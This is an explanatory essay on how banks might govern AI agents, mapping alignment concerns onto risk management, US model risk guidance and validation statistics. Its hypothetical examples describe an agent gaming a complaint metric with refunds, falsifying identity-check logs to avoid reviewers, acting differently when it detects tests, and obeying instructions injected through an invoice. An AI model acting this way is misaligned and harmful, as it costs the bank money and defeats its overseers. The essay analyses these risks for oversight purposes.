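# Expressing AI agent alignment in the language of organizational risk management

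## What do risk officers and alignment researchers each mean by "safe"?

In organizational risk management, a firm identifies what could harm it, decides how much of that harm it is willing to bear, and puts measures in place against the rest. AI alignment is the study of whether an AI system pursues what its developers and operators intend, including when no one is checking. The two fields developed separately, but both now apply to firms that deploy AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as sending a payment or editing a record, over many steps.

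Expressing alignment in the language of risk management means translating a researcher's worry (that the agent may pursue something other than what the firm wants, and may hide it) into things a firm already knows how to handle, such as a named owner or a risk limit. Banks are an obvious place to try this because they have long experience of governing the models they rely on, though their rules for models may or may not cover AI agents. A bank's risk officers and an alignment researcher would both say they want the agent to be safe, but they would mean different things by it.

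### A bank agent that can send money

A customer tells a bank's AI customer-service agent that a card payment went through twice. The agent looks up the account, compares the two entries, refunds the duplicate and adds a note to the file. The next customer asks to send $80,000 to a builder's account at another bank, which the agent is also able to do.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, built a simulation around an agent of this sort. (Both work in the Federal Reserve System, and the views are their own.) One customer session has 12 consequential steps, points where the agent calls a tool and could cause harm. They measure harm in dollars, exposed customer data and compliance breaches, and do not convert one into another because any exchange rate would hide a value judgement. Some of the agent's actions are irreversible external transfers, and when one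 goes badly wrong, the median loss is $80,000. All of these numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee chose them to make the structure visible and did not estimate them from any bank's records.

Such an agent acts directly, unlike the models banks are used to. A credit model produces a number, and a person or another system then decides what to do with it, so there is usually some time and some review in which to catch an error before it causes a loss. If the agent credits the wrong customer, the bank can reverse the entry on its own books, but it loses the money if the agent sends an irrevocable transfer to the wrong account at another bank.

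### The risk officer's vocabulary

A chief risk officer is the executive who runs a firm's risk function. They make sure that the firm knows what risks it is exposed to, that its exposure stays within limits the board has agreed to, and that the board hears quickly when exposure exceeds those limits. Some losses are acceptable, because a bank cannot lend without sometimes losing money. The chief risk officer usually has direct access to the board, so they can report bad news without going through the people it would embarrass.

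Much of what could go wrong with the customer-service agent counts as operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)* (2023), a summary of international standards from the Bank for International Settlements, treats this risk as inherent in every banking product, activity, process and system. Risk officers ask how much of it there is and who is responsible for it, and they don't expect it to reach zero.

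To settle who is responsible for a risk, firms divide the work among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. (The IIA, the international body for internal auditors, calls this the Three Lines Model.) According to the Chartered IIA, its British counterpart, the first line is the managers who run an activity, who own its risks and answer for them. The second line includes functions such as compliance and risk management, which monitor how well those managers handle risk and help risk information move up and down the firm. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of the other two. CRI's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, an accounting firm's summary of the latest version, describes the second line as having a duty to challenge management as well as support it.

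Nagaraj and Lee think this scheme applies unchanged to AI agents. The team that deploys the customer-service agent owns it and the measures that contain it. An independent agent-risk function keeps the register of agents and sets the standard for validating them, and audit tests the whole arrangement. If the agent sends $80,000 to a stranger, the loss belongs to someone like the head of customer operations, even though an outside company trained the model.

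A firm's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that its board has agreed to accept. In Nagaraj and Lee's scheme, each kind of harm has its own limit and its own owner: the treasury for money, the chief information security officer for data, and the compliance department for breaches. No owner can trade one harm for another without approval. A proposal to accept more data exposure in return for smaller financial losses, for example, goes to a risk committee or the board. A few outcomes, such as an irreversible catastrophe, cannot be traded at all.

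Risk officers assess an activity's risk before and after controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit a harmful event. They call the risk before controls the inherent risk and the risk that remains afterwards the residual risk, and they compare the residual risk with the appetite. The simulated bank shows how that comparison can mislead. Its hard limit allows an irreversible catastrophe in at most one session per thousand. Human review of the agent's actions, taken as far as possible, lowers the rate to about 6.6 in 10,000, which is within the limit. But at a million sessions a year, that is about 660 irrecoverable transfers, and the limit would allow 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a per-session probability is not a real safeguard at such volumes, and their numbers support that conclusion.

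The bank instead needs a preventive control, which stops an event from happening. For example, it could deny the agent permission to make external transfers and route those requests through a separate authorisation process. Detective controls find events during or after they happen, as when staff reconcile the day's payments each evening. They are useful if there is still time to act on what they find, so they can help with a wrong credit on the bank's own ledger but not with money that has left for good.

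Nagaraj and Lee classify human review as detection, even when the reviewer can block the action, and reserve "prevention" for making an action impossible. Many bankers would call a sign-off before payment preventive, but the stricter usage reflects a difference in reliability. In the simulation, a reviewer who looks at a harmful action blocks it nine times out of ten, and reviewers cannot look at every flagged action when many are flagged at once. An agent without permission to take an action fails every time it tries, as long as the software that enforces permissions works.

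Firms also watch risk indicators, which are numbers that tend to change before losses occur. For this agent, they might include the share of its transfers that customers dispute, or how often reviewers overrule it. An indicator is useful only if it has a threshold and someone who must act when the number crosses it. Nagaraj and Lee would add a trigger that older models rarely needed. They would have the bank validate the agent again when the vendor updates the underlying model, because one update can change everything the bank had measured.

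To a risk officer, an activity is safe when its controls work, its residual risk is within the organization's risk appetite, and someone owns that risk. The officer can judge this without forming an opinion about what the agent is trying to do.

### The alignment researcher's vocabulary

For alignment researchers, safety is entirely about what the agent is trying to do. An aligned AI system pursues what its developers and operators intend, including when no one is checking. What an agent is "trying to do" here means what its behaviour reliably steers toward, which need not imply anything about an inner life. If a customer in a hurry asks the customer-service agent to skip the identity check, an aligned agent refuses in the same way whether the bank's managers are watching or nobody is reading the log.

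Many bad outcomes have nothing to do with alignment. An agent that misreads an account number has made a mistake. If a fraudster hides instructions in an uploaded invoice and the agent obeys them, the bank has suffered a prompt injection attack. Nagaraj and Lee expect such attackers to cause most of the worst losses. Alignment researchers worry about a third case, in which a competent agent, without outside interference, works toward something its operators did not choose.

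One way to get there is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Developers train models partly by scoring what they do and strengthening whatever behavior raised the score. Suppose a customer service agent is scored on the share of sessions that end without a complaint. It could score very well by giving a refund to anyone who sounds annoyed. An agent that learns to do this is not malfunctioning in any ordinary sense. The dashboard would show satisfied customers, and the company would notice the problem only when someone added up the refunds.

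Deception of overseers is harder for a bank to handle, because detective controls, risk indicators and audits all depend on records, and the agent writes some of them. For example, a bank might let sessions with a completed identity check go straight through and hold the others for a human reviewer. An agent could then skip the check and log it as completed. A wrong log entry could be a slip, but this one serves to keep the transfer away from the reviewer who would have stopped it.

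Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. For example, a bank's test accounts might all have round balances and customers with suspiciously plain names. An agent that notices this could ask for confirmation before every test transfer and skip that step with real customers. Nagaraj and Lee warn that such a system can pass a red-team exercise (a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave) and then fail in live use, and they call this a problem with no banking analogue. That seems right for models such as credit-scoring formulas, which give the same answer whether or not they are being tested, but less so for people, since banks already know that some staff follow procedure only when auditors visit. Banks now have to suspect software of the same behavior, without a manager's usual sense of who is likely to do it.

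### Three things that pass for a guarantee

An alignment guarantee is any statement that someone offers as a reason to rely on an agent's alignment. It may be a proof about a specified property, a statistical result from tests, or an argument that rests on assumptions. A risk officer who hears "we have verified the agent" should find out which kind of guarantee the speaker means, because each kind can fail in a different way.

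Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, has recently become much faster. It used to take experts years per project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

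The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run code on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes but can't try every input. Anthropic and its partner, the company Theorem, restated each test as the property that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker checked them against those properties. Claude also patched the bugs it found along the way.

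Nobody has to trust Claude, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, even if the prover is lazy or dishonest. People do have to trust that the property is stated correctly and the machine is described accurately. According to EconoTimes, the results cover 239 entry points into the libraries, on a modelled single-threaded system with a fixed amount of memory, and they do not establish that the libraries are free of other bugs.

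*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the same point about code much closer to an AI agent. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, which sells verification work, so they have an interest in that work being difficult. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, had a Claude model formalize the company's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run settles whether the code is correct, since somebody still has to decide what "correct" means and choose the assumptions, and this becomes the hard part as proving gets easier.

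Alignment is very hard to specify formally. A computer can check "No memory error on any input under 64 megabytes" but not "Pursues what the bank intends", which there is no agreed way to write as a property of the billions of numbers that make up a model. The 123-library proofs cover what certain programs do with certain inputs and have no bearing on what Claude, or any other agent, aims at.

A proof could still be very useful to a bank. The bank might commission one showing that its payment service rejects every external transfer submitted with the agent's credentials. Within the modelled system, this would hold whatever the agent did, so the bank would have a preventive control supported by unusually strong evidence. The proof would not cover an employee whom the agent persuades to send the money, or an old system on which someone forgot to remove a permission.

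A bank is more likely to receive test results. Suppose it runs *n* independent test sessions and sees no bad transfers. If the true rate of bad transfers is *p* per session, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So after 3,000 clean sessions, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in a thousand. At a million live sessions a year, a rate just under that limit would still mean close to 1,000 bad transfers. Lowering the limit to one bad transfer a year would take about three million clean test sessions.

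That calculation also assumes that the test sessions resemble the live ones and that the agent behaves the same way in both. Attackers work to make live sessions different from the tests, and Nagaraj and Lee write that past attacks set no bound on future ones. If the agent can tell tests from live service, running three million test sessions instead of 3,000 gives the bank a more precise measurement of how it behaves in tests, but not necessarily of how it behaves in service.

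An argument from assumptions takes the form of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. For the customer-service agent, somebody might argue that it cannot cause an irrecoverable loss because its credentials do not allow external transfers and a person on a separate system approves every request it passes on. A proof could support the claim about credentials, while the claim about the approver might rest on staffing figures and a test with a few planted bad requests. The argument is about as good as the weaker of the two claims, but a sceptic can see what it depends on and which claims to challenge.

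A safety case should show more than that the developer looked for problems at deployment and found none. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for advanced AI too often show only this. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." The comparison is fair, though it makes AI seem a little better understood than it is. Developers can explain much less about why training gave a model one set of aims rather than another than aircraft engineers can about why a wing stays on.

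### Two questions about the same agent

Risk officers ask how much loss remains and who owns it, while alignment researchers ask whether good behaviour will hold in situations no one has tested. The same agent can do well on one question and badly on the other.

If the customer-service agent with the refund habit can only draft replies for a human to send, it can't give money away, though it would if it could. A risk officer can reasonably approve it because the residual risk is small. To an alignment researcher, it is still misaligned, and that matters once the business asks to let it issue refunds directly. Somebody will likely cite the agent's spotless record to support that request, but the record is spotless only because the agent lacked the permission.

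An aligned agent may also carry residual risk far outside the bank's appetite. It might be entirely faithful to the bank's intentions and still be deceived by a fraudster's invoice. In the loss database, $80,000 lost to the fraudster looks the same as $80,000 lost through a typing error or through an agent pursuing its own goals. The risk officer can often accept that, since one preventive control may deal with all three, but the alignment researcher needs to know the cause to judge where else to expect trouble. A typing error gives no reason to think that the agent will also doctor its logs.

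The two meanings of "safe" differ most after an agent has had a good year. Suppose it has handled a million sessions without a serious loss. A risk officer is right to count that as strong evidence about similar sessions, but it is much weaker evidence about the first session after a model update, or the first in which the agent has a new tool and the reviewers are offline. Collecting more ordinary sessions does little to help, because the alignment researcher is worried about a kind of session that the sample does not contain.

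Under the three lines of defence model, the head of customer operations owns the loss, despite having had no part in the training that shaped the agent's aims and having no way to inspect them. The model ensures that someone is accountable, but that person may have had no way to know about the risk.

The risk officer's question has the advantage that it can be answered by the end of the quarter, and somebody has to decide whether to switch the agent on, while the alignment researcher may never get a definite yes. Risk management also depends less on past data than its critics sometimes suppose. Banks already use reverse stress tests, in which the analyst starts from the firm's failure and works backward to whatever could have caused it. Nagaraj and Lee value the method because it suits cases where nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they consider the normal situation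 with AI agents. For the customer-service agent, the bank could suppose that it has permanently lost $5 million and ask which permissions would have made that possible. It needs no theory of the agent's aims to do so, and it may well find a permission worth removing. If it decides to keep the permission, it still has to ask what the agent would do with it.

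## Do bank model risk rules cover AI agents?

As of December 2026, bank model risk rules in the United States do not cover AI agents. The three main federal bank supervisors rewrote their guidance on model risk in April and left agents out. In November, one of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gave its examiners a separate document that covers agents but does not bind banks. A bank can still choose to put its customer-service agent through the process it uses for credit models.

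### What counted as a model in 2011

Model risk management is how banks inventory, validate, monitor and govern the models they rely on. For fifteen years, American banks based it on the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that came with it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the same text in 2017.

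The Federal Reserve and the OCC defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into a quantitative estimate. The inputs could be qualitative, even an expert's opinion, but the output had to be quantitative. A formula that uses a loan application to estimate a 3% chance of default is a model in this sense. The agencies defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs, and gave two main reasons for it. A model may contain errors, introduced at any stage from design to coding, or people may use a sound model in conditions it doesn't suit, such as applying a mortgage model to credit cards.

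The customer-service agent fits this definition badly because it produces refunds, notes and transfers, not estimates. The language model inside it is arguably a quantitative method, since it computes a probability for each possible next word, but nobody at the bank reads those probabilities. The agencies' account of risk also fits the agent badly, because they assume that somebody makes a decision after seeing the output.

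Some alignment problems fit the 2011 guidance, in which the agencies wrote that a model may produce inaccurate outputs "when viewed against the design objective and intended business uses." An agent that refunds anyone who sounds annoyed falls short of the bank's intended use even if it scores well, so a reviewer could report it as a model error. An agent that falsifies its log is harder to classify, because the agencies addressed developers' mistakes and misuse by staff but had no category for a model that works against the people checking it.

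Under a footnote in the 2011 guidance, approaches too qualitative to count as models "should also be subject to a rigorous control process." A bank that decided its agent was not a model was therefore still expected to control it rigorously.

The guiding principle was effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the competence, incentive and influence to find flaws and have them fixed. The agencies warned that business users seldom challenge a result that favours them and may take good results as a sign that model risk is low. A manager is in that position when the dashboard shows contented customers because the agent is giving money away.

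Other countries published similar guidance, according to *SR 11-7*, an explainer by the software vendor MathWorks. Firms outside banking also borrowed from the US guidance, probably because little of it is specific to banking. For example, a hospital with a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate can ask who built the model, what data they used, who checked it and who may restrict its use. The agencies also wanted the effort to match the stakes, so a small firm could adopt the outline without hiring a department to run it.

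### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

The definition of a model is narrower than in the 2011 text. A model must now use a "complex" quantitative method, which rules out simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Rule-based software is also excluded unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. Model risk now covers only adverse *financial* consequences, whereas the 2011 text also mentioned damage to a bank's reputation. (The Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that it would drop reputational risk from its examinations.) Even if agents were in scope, a strict reader could say that an agent that leaks customers' records creates model risk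 only to the extent that the leak costs money.

The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or whose activities go beyond traditional community banking.

The regulators also changed what happens to a bank that ignores the guidance. In 2011 they wrote that all banks should make their policies consistent with the guidance and its "supervisory expectations". In 2026 they wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but added in a footnote that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The promise follows from an older regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, under which OCC examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with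 any guidance but may point to guidance for examples of sound conduct. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank for departing from SR 26-2, but can fault it for handling a model unsafely and cite SR 26-2 for examples of safe handling.

AI agents appear only in another footnote. The agencies exclude generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank should use its own risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance does not cover. This is looser than the 2011 footnote, in which the agencies wanted a rigorous process for whatever fell outside the definition. Other kinds of AI stay in scope, so the guidance may cover a bank's fraud model, which scores a payment, but not the agent that sends it.

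The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July analysis by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. As of early December, there is no sign that the agencies have issued it.

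Two other documents are easy to mistake for it. Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that five agencies asked for comments on AI in March 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), dated 13 November, announced that regulators were giving the public longer to respond to a proposal about banks' outside suppliers. That proposal is separate, though it could matter to a bank that buys its agent from a vendor.

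### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) on 4 November 2026. The bulletin uses "super intelligence", or SI, for whatever federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This includes even a chatbot that tells customers when the branch opens. The term comes from an executive order published in October. Alignment researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

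The readers the OCC has in mind are examiners, the staff who inspect banks. It does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and it sets no enforceable standards. The OCC does say that the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI, since April's guidance already deals with the rest. So it wrote the document largely for the systems it had left out seven months earlier. (It also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the result.)

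The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The last column below applies each pillar to the customer-service agent.

| Pillar | Components | An example for the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | The bank writes down that the agent may refund duplicate charges, and when it must stop and ask a person |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The bank works out how bad a wrong transfer would be |
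| Control | Human controls (a person approves actions, or watches and can step in); model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | A person approves large transfers, and the agent's login reaches only the systems it needs |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | The head of customer operations owns the agent and sees how many of its transfers customers dispute |
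| Resilience | Operational resilience | Staff can suspend the agent and take over its queue |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Auditors check that suspending the agent really stops it |

The human controls also count towards oversight, and cybersecurity also counts towards resilience.

In the OCC's view, AI adds to risks that banks already classify, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. A bank should manage AI's contribution within those categories, and examiners should not treat AI as a category of its own. A bank does not have to set a separate risk appetite for AI, but the governance component says that the board and senior management *may* set one, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. The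 OCC also says explicitly that it is not asking banks to add up their AI risk. A board can therefore accept limits on fraud losses, data exposure and compliance breaches without asking how much of each comes from the same agent.

### How the customer-service agent would rank

The OCC suggests that controls could grow stronger as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may rank its uses of AI by those consequences, by how much agency it has given the system, and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. April's guidance, however, excludes both systems.

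Morrison Foerster lists more detailed factors that a bank could weigh, and the customer-service agent does poorly on nearly all of them. A wrong external transfer may cost $80,000 and cannot be undone, although a wrong refund is cheap and reversible. The agent has considerable autonomy because it takes many steps in a session without waiting for a person at each one. It reads sensitive account data. It can also access the payment system, where a failure could spread to anything else that depends on the same accounts. Its provenance is a weakness because an outside company trained the underlying model and may update it. Its explainability is limited because the bank can read what the agent did but has much less evidence of why.

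This agent belongs in or near a bank's highest tier. If it could only draft replies for a human to send, it would rank much lower, even though the data would be just as sensitive and the model just as hard to explain. If the business later asked to let it issue refunds again, that would be a material change, for which the framework suggests a new assessment. This is useful because the review would come when someone is likely to cite the agent's clean record at drafting as a reason to allow refunds.

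Letting human oversight lower an agent's rank mixes a control with consequences and transferred agency, which describe inherent risk. A bank that ranks an agent lower because a reviewer approves its transfers may then test the agent less, assuming the reviewer works. It would be safer to rank the agent as if it had no reviewer, then count the reviewer when assessing residual risk.

An alignment researcher would also notice that none of the factors concerns what the agent would do with its permissions if it were unobserved. "Transfer of agency" comes closest, but it measures how much the bank has handed over, so two agents with identical permissions get the same rank even if one has learned to falsify its logs. The monitoring component is more promising because it covers rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, but a bank would see such an event only if its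 records showed it.

### Other countries and the US states

Regulators elsewhere have mostly moved toward covering AI. Under the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, a system can count as a model even if its output is qualitative, so a language model that writes text can qualify. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Guideline E-23, from Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. It takes effect in May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that include generative AI and agents and apply across the financial sector. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the large economies, took up sound practices for AI in 2026, but its documents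 don't bind firms until a national regulator adopts them.

CRA describes these approaches as increasingly divergent. At an international bank, the same customer-service agent could count as a model in London, and so be subject to validation and record-keeping requirements, but fall outside the model guidance in New York.

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, also have guidance on AI. Their umbrella group published a guide for examiners in September 2026, with questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Like the OCC's framework, the guide is optional for examiners. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, so its risk officer may have to explain the same agent to two sets of examiners who use different documents.

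### A bad fit removed, or a gap left open?

In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, told the White House's science office that it wanted clarity on how model risk guidance applied to AI. When the agencies excluded agents six months later, the American Bankers Association welcomed the room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article accepts much of the industry's case, arguing that the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, suited predictable statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing even careful deployment.

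The definition of a model fits software that makes payments poorly, because it describes estimates that people use to make decisions. But the poor fit is a weaker argument for dropping the rest of the rules. A bank can list its agents, give each one an owner and have someone independent look for faults in it, even if the agent's output isn't a number. The OCC seems to agree. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the November framework treats certain principles of model risk management as possibly instructive for AI, with adjustments for systems whose answers vary or that a vendor keeps updating.

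The agencies' stated reason was the speed of change. That is a reason to avoid detailed requirements, which would soon be out of date, but a much weaker reason to avoid broad principles, which made up most of SR 11-7. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, points out that banks have to deal with the risks of these systems whether or not anyone can write definitive guidance about them.

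The article in American Banker says the danger is in removing a framework "without replacing it". It predicts that examiners will keep asking about AI, and that guidance may not stay optional just because agencies call it guidance. There is a precedent for this, since the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 had legally been a rule, although the agencies had issued it as guidance.

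Events since April fit that prediction fairly well. In May the OCC hinted at further guidance, as Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) noted. By June, supervisors had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, Harker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) argued that examiners could make sure AI systems were safe with their existing tools and did not need new rules. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026) cited six people familiar with the matter as saying that banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks. The OCC's framework followed three weeks later.

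In August, however, the OCC and FDIC made it harder for examiners to criticise a bank. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks "rather than process and documentation concerns." An examiner could surely call the customer-service agent's possible losses material, since the 660 irrecoverable transfers a year in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation would come to about $53 million at $80,000 each. But an examiner might instead find that the bank has never checked whether the agent behaves differently when tested, or that nobody compares its log entries with an independent record. Those are concerns about process and documentation, and they are also the main warning a bank would get of an agent that hides what it does. An examiner might still tie them to a large possible loss, but would have to make that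 case before any loss had occurred.

Some politicians want federal action to close the gap. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap limits on bank examiners because of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse federal agencies' direction on agentic AI.

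Until one of them succeeds, the exclusion looks more like a gap than a correction of scope, and examiners can fill only part of it. Two banks that buy the same agent may face different questions from examiners, and neither will know in advance which answers would be acceptable. Each bank's chief risk officer has to decide whether to validate the agent as if it were a model, knowing that a competitor may not.

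## Can model validation show that an agent is aligned?

In model validation, a part of model risk management, a bank checks whether a model performs as expected and where it stops being reliable. A bank can voluntarily validate its customer-service agent, even though federal guidance no longer covers agents. Validation would show how the agent behaves in the cases tested, and it might well reveal a permission that nobody meant to grant. It would not show that the agent is aligned, because alignment also concerns untested cases, including those in which the agent believes it is unobserved.

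Banks developed validation for models such as credit-scoring models, and some of its steps apply to an agent better than others.

### Listing the agent and ranking it

The inventory entry for a credit-scoring model typically lists the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, which business relies on it and whether it has passed validation. The validator also ranks the model by materiality, the Federal Reserve's term for the combination of a model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio that depends on it. An immaterial model may need little more than an inventory entry and some monitoring.

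*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points out that several of these fields can change for an agent without anyone at the bank reporting a change. The agent's purpose changes if someone edits its system prompt, the standing instructions it works under. Its inputs vary with the documents it retrieves. Its validation can become outdated overnight because the vendor may replace the underlying model on a schedule the bank doesn't control. The paper therefore proposes generating the entry from the agent's configuration files. The entry would include the model version, the list of tools and a digital fingerprint of the prompt, so that software can detect when any of them changes.

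Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. (Hsu led the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency.) They would profile each deployment separately, because the same product poses a different risk with read-only credentials than with live ones. They also sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. Adding a note to a customer's file is reversible, while moving funds is not, so the customer-service agent's entry would have to list both.

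An inventory like this is worth having, and a bank could build one now. It records what the agent is and what it may do, but it has no field for the agent's aims, because at this stage the validator would have nothing to enter there.

### Asking why it should work

The next step is to review conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. A credit-scoring model, for example, rests on a theory that a validator can challenge. People who have missed payments default more often, so a missed payment should raise the estimated risk. If it lowers the estimate, the data or the code probably contains an error.

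Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model behaves well. The developer can describe the training and report that behaviour improved, but several aims could have produced the same improvement. One agent may have learned to settle complaints correctly, and another to satisfy whatever process scores it. The two behave identically as long as the scoring is right, and the validator can't tell from the design documents which one the bank has bought.

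The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept that checking a model against theory is not always practical. For some models, they suggest measures of interpretability (how far people can understand a model's workings) or benchmarking against other models. The bank could benchmark its agent by running a second vendor's agent on the same sessions and studying where the two disagree. This would catch errors specific to one agent, but not behavior that both learned from similar training.

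The validator can still review everything around the model in the ordinary way. For example, they can check whether the $80,000 limit is built into the payment software or only written in the prompt, and whether the agent's login can reach accounts it doesn't need. Somebody can explain how these parts of the system are designed, and a flaw in them may matter more to the bank than anything inside the model.

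### Comparing what it did with what should have happened

In outcomes analysis, the validator compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose a bank made 10,000 loans, each with an estimated 3% chance of default. It should see about 300 defaults. If the loans are independent, anything from roughly 267 to 333 is consistent with chance. If 450 borrowers default, the model is wrong. The method works well here because defaults are common enough to count.

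The customer-service agent doesn't produce an estimate that the validator can check, so the validator has to decide what the right action would have been. The validator can use the ledger to check whether a card payment went through twice, but whether the agent should have sent $80,000 to a builder depends on what the agent knew and what it asked. The agent may also take a different path each time, checking the customer's identity first in one session and last in the next. As Narayanan and Nagaraj observe, a validation pass covers only the paths the agent took during that pass.

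In response, Hsu and colleagues would have a bank claim only that an agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. Validators then run each scenario repeatedly. They count completed tasks and attempts at prohibited actions, and check whether the agent stops when a request falls outside its remit. Some results are floors, meaning a failure blocks approval however good the average is. For this agent, one floor might be that no transfer leaves before the identity check is complete.

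A validation claim limited to stated conditions can be proved false, which makes it much more useful to a risk committee than a general assurance that the agent is safe. The claim is precise because it covers only those conditions, so it does not answer the alignment researcher's question of how the agent will behave outside them.

### How many clean tests would be enough?

Serious failures should be rare, so the validator's tests will often produce none. After *n* independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to an agent that handles a million sessions a year.

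| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bad sessions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 250,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 12 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Narayanan and Nagaraj would require at least 500 samples of a top-tier agent's reasoning before it goes live, along with tests using hostile inputs. They intend the samples as a baseline for later monitoring, not as a bound on failures. But a manager who hears about 500 clean runs could easily mistake them for such a bound, and the first row shows how weak it would be.

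Three million tests equal three years of this agent's live traffic. The bank could run simulated sessions faster, but it would have to start again whenever the vendor changed the model. If the vendor releases a new version every quarter, each version handles about 250,000 live sessions. If one test fails, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the bank would need 4.7 million tests to support the same claim.

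The tests also have to be independent, and three million different scenarios are more than anyone will write. A bank might write 3,000 and run each a thousand times. If the agent always did the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats would add no information, and the bound would be one in a thousand. For cases in between, the standard correction in survey statistics is to divide the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario. With a correlation of only 0.1, the three million runs count as about 30,000 independent ones, and the bound is about one in 10,000.

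### Who can challenge the result?

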